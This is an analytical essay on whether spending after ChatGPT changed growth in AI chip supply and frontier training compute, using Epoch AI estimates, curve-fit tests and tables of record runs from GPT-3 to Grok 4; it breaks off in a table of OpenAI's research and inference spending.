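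Nvidia's sales went from 30% below the path to well above it within a year, and have stayed at around twice the path or a little less. This is close to a pure level jump. If the growth of 2023 had been a lasting slope break, sales would have kept pulling away from the path, more than doubling their lead every year. Sales in 2025 were about 7 to 11 months ahead of the path.

The case for a small slope break on top of the jump depends mainly on the 2.3x baseline, under which the lead still grew somewhat in 2024. With a 2.5x baseline, almost none of that growth remains. The estimates are too rough to show which baseline is right.

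The installed-chip series raises a more serious objection because it shows no surge in 2023. It puts growth in Nvidia's installed computing power at about 1.7x in 2023 and 2.7x in 2024, an average of 2.1x a year, which is slower than before ChatGPT. Taken alone, this series would suggest that supply never rose above its earlier trend.

The two sources differ mostly for 2022. The installed series implies that data centers added about 520,000 H100e of A100-generation chips that year, while the sales data show about 230,000 H100e sold but omit most of January. Different price assumptions probably explain much of the gap. The installed series uses an assumed price decline of 30% a year after a chip's launch, so each dollar of revenue corresponds to more chips. Its mix of chips is also estimated from known data centers, which cover only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales.

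The sales data are more believable. If the same revenue had bought 520,000 H100e, Nvidia would have had to sell A100s for a little over $5,000 each, but press reports from 2023 put the price at about $10,000. At the lower price, the A100 would also have offered much more computing power per dollar than the H100, so it's hard to see why customers would have rushed to switch. Still, because the sources disagree, the size of the level jump is much less certain than the surge in sales.

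### Why 3.3x a year is misleading

An older Epoch AI estimate, still widely quoted, is that the supply of computing power has grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch fitted a single exponential trend to quarterly sales. A year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5x gives 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5, and the cube root is about 3.3. The estimate is therefore an average of two very different periods, neither of which had steady 3.3x growth.

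The average also depends on when the data end. One more year at 2.5x would lower it from 3.3x to 3.1x without any change in the underlying growth. The choice of rate makes a large difference to a forecast, since three years at 3.3x would multiply supply by 36 and three years at 2.5x would multiply it by 16.

Gaps in the data also make the older figure overstate growth. AMD, Amazon and Huawei appear only from the first quarter of 2024, when they supplied about 25% of the computing power in that version of the data. Adding them raises the total by about a third in one quarter, even if nobody sold more chips. Epoch AI considered the effect on the trend minimal, and its Amazon figures were too high at the time, so the real distortion is smaller than this, though still upward.

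A one-time jump in the level of chip sales should make the total stock of chips grow unusually fast for a while and then more slowly, and the stock is now following that pattern. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the stock's annual growth had slowed to 2.6x by November 2026, almost the same as the growth rate of sales. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, at 4.6x, because the newest chips handle that work better than you would expect from their basic speed.

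### Why growth returned to about its old rate

The most likely reason is that companies could shift their budgets toward AI chips only once. Nvidia's AI chip sales equaled about 6% of hyperscaler capex in 2022. Worldwide spending on AI chips equaled roughly 25% of hyperscaler capex in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. These ratios are only a rough guide to budget shares, because many other companies also bought chips and the 2022 figure covers only Nvidia, but they show a large shift between 2022 and 2024 that then stopped.

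Once AI chips had displaced many ordinary purchases and their share of capex had settled, the computing power sold could grow only through larger budgets and better performance per dollar. Capex has grown 1.72x a year since 2023 and performance per dollar 1.49x. Multiplying the two gives 2.6x a year, close to the 2.5x that Epoch AI measures.

The later spending could still have had an effect even though growth returned to its old rate. If capex had kept growing at its earlier 1.28x a year and AI chips had held a steady share of it, the supply of computing power would have grown only about 1.9x a year. On this view, the extra money of 2025 and 2026 kept supply growing at its old pace. This assumes that the share would not have risen further without the investment wave, which nobody can check.

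Growth may already be slowing again. The price data imply that sales of computing power grew about 2.9x a year from early 2024 to late 2025. The average up to mid-2026 is lower, at 2.5x, which suggests slower growth in the latest quarters. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a slowdown, but says it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

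A new generation of chips can quickly increase the computing power sold, as happened with Google's TPUs. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, slightly more than Nvidia sold in the second quarter of 2025.

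## Did the largest training runs break from their earlier growth rate?

The largest known training runs show no clear break from their earlier growth. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the top-5 language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The record runs of 2025 were close to the earlier trend. But a moderate speed-up would be hard to detect. If all of the extra growth in spending (1.34x a year) had gone into the largest run, its compute would have grown about 6.7x a year instead of 5x. There are too few runs, and their compute estimates are too uncertain, to tell those two rates apart.

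The next table lists the main record-setting training runs since GPT-3. Release dates and compute estimates come from a list of models that Epoch AI published with its trend for all notable models. The table omits a few smaller increases in the record, such as Google's FLAN in 2021. The last two columns project compute forward from GPT-3, each at a constant growth rate.

| Record run | Release | FLOP (units of 10^25) | Growth since the row above, per year | Path at 4x a year | Path at 5x a year |
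|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 0.031 | | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | 0.25 | 3.1x | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | 2.1 | 9.5x | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | Dec 2023 | 5.0 | 3.3x | 4.1 | 9.0 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 35 | 5.0x | 22 | 62 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Jul 2025 | 50 | 2.5x | 37 | 116 |

Record training compute rose 68-fold in the 2.8 years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about 4.5x a year. It rose 24-fold in the 2.3 years from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 4x a year. Based on these two comparisons alone, growth slowed a little after ChatGPT.

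Every record-setting training run from GPT-4 onward falls between the two constant-growth paths. Epoch AI made the same comparison in May 2024 for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are a fairer test because they came out later, so nobody could have chosen the growth rates to fit them.

Growth from one record-setting run to the next is far less steady. It was fastest by far between PaLM and GPT-4, at 9.5x a year, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before it released ChatGPT. Dating the speed-up by GPT-4's release would wrongly attribute it to ChatGPT.

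### How Epoch AI tested for a break

The most thorough published test is Epoch AI's study of May 2024. It used 333 estimates of training compute for notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as Epoch AI's 2022 paper. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, is historically important or has many users.

That group includes many small models, so Epoch AI also studied frontier models separately. It counts a model as frontier if its training compute ranked in the top 10 when it was released, even if larger runs later pushed it out of the top 10.

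Epoch AI then fitted four curves to the logarithm of training compute:

- A simple exponential has the same growth factor throughout.
- A kinked exponential has one slope break and no level jump.
- A discontinuous exponential has one slope break and can have a level jump at the same moment.
- Under hyperbolic growth, the growth factor itself keeps rising.

The discontinuous curve uses the interrupted time series equation of Lopez Bernal and colleagues, except that Epoch AI searched for the best-fitting break date instead of fixing it in advance. To guard against fitting noise, Epoch AI compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls when a curve fits more closely and rises with every extra parameter. Analysts usually treat a gap of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

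The scores can only be compared within a column, because each column uses different models. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are Go-playing systems from DeepMind.

| Curve | Notable models | Top 10 | Top 10 without two AlphaGo systems | Notable language models | Top-10 language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1,351.9 | 239.3 | 222.4 | 682.7 | 151.2 |
| Kinked | 1,358.1 | 201.4 | 201.5 | 693.2 | 136.3 |
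| Discontinuous | 1,361.3 | 195.1 | 203.2 | 694.8 | 135.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 1,354.5 | 276.1 | 261.6 | 693.3 | 169.9 |
| Date of the break in the best-fitting curve | no break | Jun 2018 | Jan 2018 | no break | Jun 2020 |

The data are strong evidence that growth in frontier models' training compute slowed around 2018. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, which leaves out the two AlphaGo systems, growth falls to 4.2x a year after January 2018, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The slowdown could have started any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. For the top-10 language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year in mid-2020, around the launch of GPT-3. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started far behind other kinds of AI and grew unusually fast until they caught up.

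Excluding the two models that did not fit the trend seems justified. Epoch AI treated them as outliers because most of their computing went into playing simulated games to produce training data. Its newer list puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which ranked fifth at its release. Google's 2016 translation system, which held the record, used about ten times as much.

One result points to a break in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but the evidence for it is weak. For notable language models, the best discontinuous curve breaks in that month, with growth of 71x a year afterwards. Its score is 12 points worse than the simple exponential's, and the 90% interval for the later growth runs from 3.9x to 9,773x a year. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data, the discontinuous curve scored better in only 35% of them.

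Epoch AI also looked at individual companies, of which Google is the most interesting because it declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT and then released Gemini Ultra, whose training run was 20 times the size of PaLM's. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Google's training runs had begun to grow faster. The discontinuous curve had a much better BIC score than the simple one, but it was worse at predicting models left out of the fit, and small changes in the method turned the break from an acceleration into a slowdown.

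### What the 2024 test could not see

The study is good evidence about 2018, but its data end too early to show much about the investment wave. They stop in May 2024, nine months before anyone released a model trained on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Nearly all the runs in the study used computing capacity that companies had planned or ordered before their total capex began to grow quickly.

The method also made a late break hard to find. Epoch AI sensibly required at least ten models on each side of a break, but this ruled out a break near the end of the data. Each curve could also break only once. If growth slowed sharply in 2018 and then sped up slightly in 2023, the fitted curve would break in 2018, and the later change would be averaged into the growth rate for all the years after that.

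Epoch AI estimated that training compute for all notable models, not just those at the frontier, grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The middle estimate is close to the long-run rate of 4.1x a year, but the interval also includes half and double that rate. Epoch AI said it could not rule out an acceleration.

Comparing older estimates with current ones can also suggest a false break, because much of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in definition. Epoch AI estimated in a 2022 paper that compute for "large-scale" models grew 2.3x a year between 2016 and 2022, compared with today's estimate of 5x. Epoch selected the models in the 2022 paper by how far they stood above the average of their time, while the newer estimate uses the top 10 by compute. Applied to the 2024 data from 2010 onward, the older definition gives 3.7x a year and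 the top-10 definition gives 5.3x.

### The trend since then

Newer data have hardly changed the estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for top-10 language models had grown 5.0x a year since mid-2020. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) used a general trend of 4.6x a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI still put growth for top-5 language models since 2020 at 5x a year, a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold.

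At 5x a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years, about the time from early 2020 to late 2025. If the trend had continued until November 2026, the total would be nearer 50,000-fold. The 10,000-fold estimate is therefore probably based on few models from 2026, or on 2026 models that were no larger than those of 2025.

For notable models of every size, the estimated growth rate since 2010 has risen slightly. The 2024 study gave 4.1x a year, while the newer list, which covers 428 models through September 2025, gives 4.4x in its headline and 4.7x in the underlying regression. Faster recent growth could explain the rise, but so could changes to the database, such as revised estimates for old models. The 90% intervals also overlap.

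The median training compute of notable models can jump even when the largest training runs don't grow, because it depends on how many small models enter the database. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition between countries, calculates that this median rose 48-fold in 2024 and then only 1.35-fold in 2025. Yet in Epoch AI's list, no model released in 2024 used more training compute than Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023.

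The largest release of each year is also a bad guide to the growth rate, in this case because it varies so much from year to year. Its training compute rose 1.35-fold in 2022 and 19-fold in 2023, fell by a quarter in 2024, and rose 13-fold in 2025, an average of about 4x a year. Some of this variation comes from the timing of Gemini Ultra's release in December 2023. If Google had released it five weeks later, the increase in 2023 would have been smaller and 2024 would have set a record.

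Measured by the training compute of the best models, growth slowed sharply after ChatGPT. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is growth of at most 1.6x a year. The largest runs kept growing about 5x a year, but they did not always produce the most capable models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

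### Top 1, top 5 or top 10

Epoch AI found that its growth estimate barely depends on how many models count as the frontier. Training compute grew between 5.2x and 5.4x a year from 2010 to May 2024 for every choice from the top 5 to the top 20. But each estimate is a single rate over 14 years, and a comparison of growth before and after ChatGPT is much less robust.

The next table makes that comparison with Epoch AI's newer list. It gives the largest, fifth-largest and tenth-largest runs released by each of three dates: GPT-3's release in May 2020, ChatGPT's in November 2022 and Grok 4's in July 2025. The periods before and after ChatGPT's release are 2.5 and 2.6 years long. This method is cruder than fitting a curve through every frontier model, but it shows more clearly which models affect the result most.

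| Run | May 2020 (FLOP) | Nov 2022 (FLOP) | Jul 2025 (FLOP) | Growth a year before ChatGPT | Growth a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.4x | 7.4x |
| Largest, including GPT-4 in Nov 2022 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.4x | 3.4x |
| Fifth-largest | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.6x | 3.2x |
| Fifth-largest, counting PaLM once | 3.3 × 10^22 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
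| Tenth-largest | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 4.5x | 4.5x |

When models are dated by release, the growth rate of the largest training run tripled after ChatGPT. This is the strongest apparent evidence in the data for a break, but it depends entirely on the date used for GPT-4. If GPT-4 is dated to August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, three months before ChatGPT's release, the growth rate falls after ChatGPT.

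Training dates suit this question better than release dates, because a response to ChatGPT could only affect runs that companies had not yet finished. However, training dates are much harder to find. If every lab waited seven months to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, using release dates would shift the whole series by seven months and leave its growth rate unchanged, but uneven delays distort it. Moving only GPT-4 to August 2022, when it finished training, raises annual growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 from 4.5x to 6.7x and lowers it between GPT-4 and Grok 4 from 3.9x to 3.0x. The release delay of one model therefore changes measured growth by more than the effect we are looking for would.

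The growth rate for the fifth-largest run depends on whether related models are counted separately. Four of the top five in November 2022 were PaLM and later versions of it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM), which all have about the same training compute because they share one original run. Counting them as one model changes the result from a slowdown after ChatGPT to a speed-up. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 also count as one model, growth after ChatGPT is 4.3x a year, still faster than before.

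Compute for the tenth-largest run grew equally fast in both periods. This is the most reliable of the three measures because no single release can move it far. But it is also the least relevant to sudden jumps at the frontier, because a surge at one or two labs doesn't show up in it until several others have caught up.

### Could the data have shown an effect?

If the whole 1.34x yearly excess in spending had reached the largest run, with no change in chip prices, run length or the share of chips given to training, its compute would have grown about 6.7x a year instead of 5x. The largest run would then have been 34% above its earlier path after one year and 80% above it after two.

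Those gaps are small compared with the errors in the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database behind these trends, gives each entry a confidence label. "Confident", the best label, means the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, "Likely" to within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" to within a factor of 30. The gap between the two paths, growing at 1.34x a year, would take almost four years to reach a factor of 3.

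Averaging over many models reduces such errors, so the better question is how long a fitted trend would need. The published interval of 4x to 6x gives a rough answer. It comes from about 5.7 years of top-5 language models. If models keep arriving at the same rate with the same scatter, the uncertainty of a fitted growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on the length of the period:

> uncertainty over T years = uncertainty over 5.7 years × (5.7 / T)^1.5

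Growth estimates from a shorter period are less reliable because the period contains fewer models and those models span less time, so random differences between them change the slope of the fitted line more. Here is what an analyst would see if growth had risen to 6.7x.

| Years of data after the change | Expected 90% interval for growth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5x to 18x |
| 3 | 3.9x to 11x |
| 4 | 4.7x to 9.5x |
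| 5 | 5.2x to 8.6x |

The interval excludes the old rate of 5x a year only after about five years. If the change began in February 2025 with the first models from the new clusters, it would not be detectable until 2030. Growth would have to reach about 13x a year to be distinguishable from the old rate after two years.

A real test would be even harder, because this calculation assumes that the analyst already knows when the change happened and exactly how fast the frontier was growing before. It also assumes that new models are as well documented as old ones, but they are less so. There are also few models to work with. Epoch AI could find only 38 top-5 language models released after 2020 with a known training time, and in a typical year since 2010 only about three models used more than a tenth of the largest run's training compute.

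A one-time jump in the compute used by the largest runs would be even easier to miss than a change in its growth rate. Training compute growing 5x a year doubles in about five months, so if the largest run had jumped to twice its earlier trend, as Nvidia's chip sales roughly did, records would have come about five months early. Nobody could notice that shift in a series where 14 months separated Gemini Ultra and Grok 3.

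The extra spending could have had an effect even if the trend stayed steady. The 5x rate since 2020 already includes several years after ChatGPT. If the spending reached the largest runs, their growth might have slowed to about 3.7x a year (5 / 1.34) without it, and the investment wave would have prevented a slowdown instead of causing a speed-up. Data on training runs can't distinguish this from the possibility that the spending made no difference to the largest runs.

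The data can exclude a huge and lasting jump. If the largest known run had grown 10x a year since GPT-4, it would have reached 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025, almost nine times the estimate for Grok 4. The estimate for a single poorly documented model could be off by that much, but for such a jump to have gone undetected, several other labs would also have had to hide or underreport runs of that size.

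### What the labs stopped disclosing

Any delayed response should appear in 2025 and 2026, the years with the worst data. In 2020 OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute. Epoch AI had estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, and since then it has had to guess at more of the important ones.

A review by Epoch AI in mid-2025 identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave no compute estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but marked the figure as speculative. The estimate was based on the model being clearly larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and possibly comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

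When a lab gives no details about hardware or data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve linking compute to performance for models whose training compute it knows, then uses that curve to find the compute that matches the new model's scores. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true figures for several known models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and one was 4.6 times too high. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because some of their performance comes from extra compute used while answering.

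Estimates of the same run can differ by more than that. Epoch AI's mid-2025 review put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while its later list puts it at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. For Grok 3, the later figure is lower, 3.5 × 10^26 instead of 4.6 × 10^26. This revision alone lowers the estimated growth between GPT-4 and Grok 3 from 4.9x to 4.3x a year.

xAI's runs matter most, because they hold the record. Transformer reported in 2025 that some people thought xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, a claim it called dubious, while other estimates were closer to 10^26. If Grok 4 used 10^27 FLOP, growth since GPT-4 was 5.3x a year. If it used 10^26, growth was only 2.0x. The first would be a slight speed-up over the period from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the second would be a severe slowdown.

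Missing models probably make growth look somewhat slower than it was, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a great deal of computing power and publish little about their runs. Suppose we add Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at Epoch AI's speculative values and assume that the five language models without a figure used 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. The tenth-largest run in July 2025 then rises from 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its growth since ChatGPT rises from 4.5x to 5.5x a year. That would be a modest speed-up, but it depends on invented numbers for five models, some of which may share an original run.

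Forecasts of the number of large models are hard to check for the same reason. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its list to September 2025 has three models above that threshold. Either labs trained fewer of these models than Epoch AI expected, or they published too little about them for anyone to count them.

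### Guesses about 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, though larger runs may well have happened since Grok 4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether an unusually large run explains the model's jump in capability, but its author could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models.

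Outsiders have guessed at Mythos's training compute. Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first put it at around 10^27 FLOP, based on how much computing Anthropic had, and later lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10^26. A commenter on the same forum post assumed that a lab devoted 300 megawatts to the run in late 2025, enough for about 200,000 H100s, which together perform about 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Three months at 40% utilization then gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

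That calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second as in the 16-bit arithmetic common in earlier runs. At 16 bits, the same chips running for the same time would perform about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Part of any growth in FLOP between GPT-4 and the models of 2026 may therefore come from less precise arithmetic, which requires no investment.

The New York Times put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Parekh adds that this is fifty million times as much as GPT-1, which works out to about 9 × 10^26.

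The table compares these with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Only the top row comes from Epoch AI's list, and everything about Mythos is a guess. The last column shows how large a run would need to be to match 5x annual growth since GPT-4.

| Model | FLOP | Source | Growth a year since GPT-4 | 5x path from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | 3.9x | 9 × 10^26 |
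| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | Greenblatt's revised guess | 2.8x | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | forum comment | 3.8x | 2.9 × 10^27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, by October 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 | New York Times, cited by Parekh | 2.9x | 6.8 × 10^27 |

All of these estimates imply growth below 4x a year since GPT-4. If they are roughly right, the frontier in 2026 was behind its earlier trend, even though the extra spending should have pushed it ahead. But estimates like these can easily be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the largest training run of 2026 may be one that nobody outside its lab has tried to estimate.

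A lab could have reached the 5x path by October 2026 only by combining several data centers or training for unusually long. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 each month, using 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP a month. At that rate, the whole site could have completed the forum comment's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. The 5x path would require a run of 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, which would have taken the same site 16 months, or about eight with 8-bit arithmetic. Lee expected the leading site's capacity to more than double by the end of 2026, which would cut those times by more than half, but too late for a model released in October.

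## Why did the largest training runs not speed up when spending did?

There are probably two main reasons. The largest training runs were already growing faster than the world's supply of computing power, so a bigger supply mostly helped them keep growing at the same rate. AI labs also used most of their new chips to serve users and run experiments, especially after September 2024, when researchers found cheaper ways to improve a model than a bigger main training run.

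### What growth of 5x a year requires

Training compute can grow because runs last longer, because chips provide more computing power per dollar, or because labs spend more on chips. Epoch AI estimates that training times for top-5 language models have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. A dollar has bought about 1.49x as much computing power each year since 2023. Dividing the 5x yearly growth in training compute by both figures leaves about 2.4x, the yearly growth in spending on chips for the largest run.

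| Source of growth | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.4x |
| More computing power per dollar | 1.49x |
| More money spent on the run's chips | 2.4x |
| Training compute | 5x |

Rising capex and better chips have increased the supply of new computing power by only about 2.5x a year since 2024. The computing power used at any one time for the largest run grew faster, by about 3.6x a year (5 / 1.4), so its share of the world's chips must have risen about 1.4x a year. Supply was also growing 2.3x to 2.5x a year before ChatGPT, so this share was already rising then.

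This result holds across most of the uncertainty in the estimates. If training compute grew 4x to 6x a year and run length grew 1.3x to 1.5x, the computing power behind the largest run grew 2.7x to 4.6x, which is above 2.5x even at the low end.

Epoch AI's hardware records support the same conclusion. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in the number of chips accounts for about 48% of compute growth among the top 5 runs, compared with 40% among the top 10. If compute grows 5x a year, a 48% share means 2.2x as many chips each year. Each generation of chips has also been more expensive than the last, so spending growth of 2.4x a year is plausible.

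Epoch AI's trend for the cost of training frontier models is 3.5x a year. This is higher than the 2.4x because the cost of a run also depends on how long the lab uses the chips. A lab that trains for four months instead of two pays twice as much for the same cluster. Multiplying 2.4x by the 1.4x growth in run length gives about 3.4x, close to Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI also estimates that the purchase cost of the largest run's hardware, including servers, switches and cables, grew about 3x a year. That is still above 2.4x, partly because chips improved more slowly before 2023. If chips improve 1.35x a year, spending has to grow 2.6x a year.

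Run length can't keep supplying its part of the growth. A lab that starts early gets more training time but commits to older chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The value of a run of length L is then proportional to:

> L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3x a year and in hardware at 1.35x, so g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.4. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's published result. On current trends, training runs would reach that length in May 2027, though the 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training compute would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year unless labs added chips faster.

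### Did the surge keep the trend going?

If the largest runs relied on a fast-growing supply of chips, the investment wave may have kept their compute growing 5x a year, whereas capex on its earlier path would have supported only about 3.7x. Over three years, compute would grow 125-fold at the higher rate and 52-fold at the lower one.

Total capex doesn't explain the timing very well, though. Capex was below its earlier path in both 2023 and 2024, and xAI already had 200,000 H100e running at Colossus 1 by February 2025. But by then a larger share of capex was going to AI chips, which helped raise Nvidia's sales of computing power to about twice their earlier path. If halving that supply had also halved the largest run, Grok 4 would have had 12 times GPT-4's training compute instead of 24 times, and training compute would have grown 2.9x a year between the two models instead of 3.9x.

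Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from xAI, which was founded after ChatGPT's release and set the last two training compute records in Epoch AI's data. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate by July 2025 would have been OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 would have been only 2.7x a year. But if xAI hadn't existed, other companies would probably have bought some of its chips, and one of them might have trained a larger model.

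If labs could have trained models this large without the surge in spending, then the surge did not sustain the trend. Planning documents could show this, for example if Microsoft and OpenAI had already decided by the fall of 2022 to build a cluster of 100,000 H100s for 2024. In that case, the later rush for chips mattered much less.

With fewer chips, labs might also have devoted a larger share of them to the main run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 200,000 H100s in the middle of that year, judging by its totals at the start and end of the year, so GPT-4.5 used about a fifth to a half of its computing power. With half as many chips, OpenAI would have needed 40% to 100% of them for the same run.

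Tying up a large share of a company's chips for one training run would have been hard to justify. Discussing a 10^27 FLOP run in 2025, Josh You told the publication Transformer that using around half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for users and experiments. So the argument that the spending surge sustained the trend is fairly strong for 2024.

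### What forecasters expected before ChatGPT

Forecasts from before the surge offer another test. If well-informed people expected growth of 5x a year to slow and it didn't, something they had not foreseen may have kept it going. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), the best-known forecast of a slowdown, was published in January 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It argued that growth in training compute would break from its trend within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

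They gave three reasons, starting with cost. They calculated that if the trend continued and the cloud price of Google's AI chips stayed constant, the largest run would already cost over $450 million by the end of 2021.

| Date | The largest run would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5bn) |
| May 2023 | the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25bn) |
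| October 2024 | a year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy ($450bn) |
| June 2026 | the entire US economy |

Cheaper computing hardly helped. The last date moved by only five months if computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and by eleven months if it doubled every two years.

The second reason was chip supply. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centers each year. Even at that rate, by December 2025 training one model on the trend would have required every chip in every data center for three years. They acknowledged that 35 million was probably too high, and it was, since Nvidia sold only about 174,000 of its main AI chips in the last quarter of 2022. By their reasoning, a smaller supply would have run out even sooner.

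Lohn and Musser's third reason was the difficulty of making so many chips work together. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy of the model spread over 280. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and Lohn and Musser thought the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

Their conclusion was correct, but it concerned a much faster trend. They started from a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, in which the compute of the largest runs doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5x a year. Had that continued, the largest run in July 2025 would have used roughly 900 times as much compute as Grok 4. GPT-3 was already well below the line in 2020, at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days instead of the expected 20,000. (One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.)

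Their cost method gives a very different forecast if growth is 5x a year. Starting from their estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3 and holding prices constant, the cost of the largest run would reach that of the National Ignition Facility in early 2025 and that of the Higgs search around the end of 2025. Their cost argument therefore gave no strong reason to expect 5x growth to slow before about 2025.

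Actual costs also rose much less than this. At Lohn and Musser's 2021 prices, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, but Epoch AI puts its cost at around $500 million. Their estimate for the next model, GPT-4, was closer. They calculated that a GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training seven months later, used about half that.

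Another forecast from early 2022, by Epoch AI, was more optimistic. It assumed that training compute was doubling every six months, or growing 4x a year, and asked how long spending could support that growth. It considered three scenarios, in which fast growth lasted 8, 12 or 18 more years depending on how quickly computing got cheaper, and gave the 8-year scenario a weight of 75%. Its central projection for the largest run in 2025 was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

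Grok 4 used about six times the compute in the central projection, but this doesn't show an effect of the surge, because the forecast was too low from the start. GPT-4 had already reached the bottom of the 2025 range in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. If we extend the projection backward at 4x a year, GPT-4 was at least as far above it as Grok 4, so the gap did not widen after ChatGPT.

Neither forecast shows that experts expected growth of 5x a year to slow between 2023 and 2025. The argument that the spending surge sustained this growth therefore depends on chip supply calculations and on xAI's role.

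### Where the new computing power went

Even the largest training run uses a tiny part of the world's computing power. AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. If it had been possible to connect them all, they could have repeated Grok 4's training in about 22 hours, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

Serving users (inference) took a fast-growing share of the spending, as the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show. OpenAI's 2025 inference figure is rough because it is the company's total cloud bill minus its projected research budget.

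| | Research and development | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 74% |
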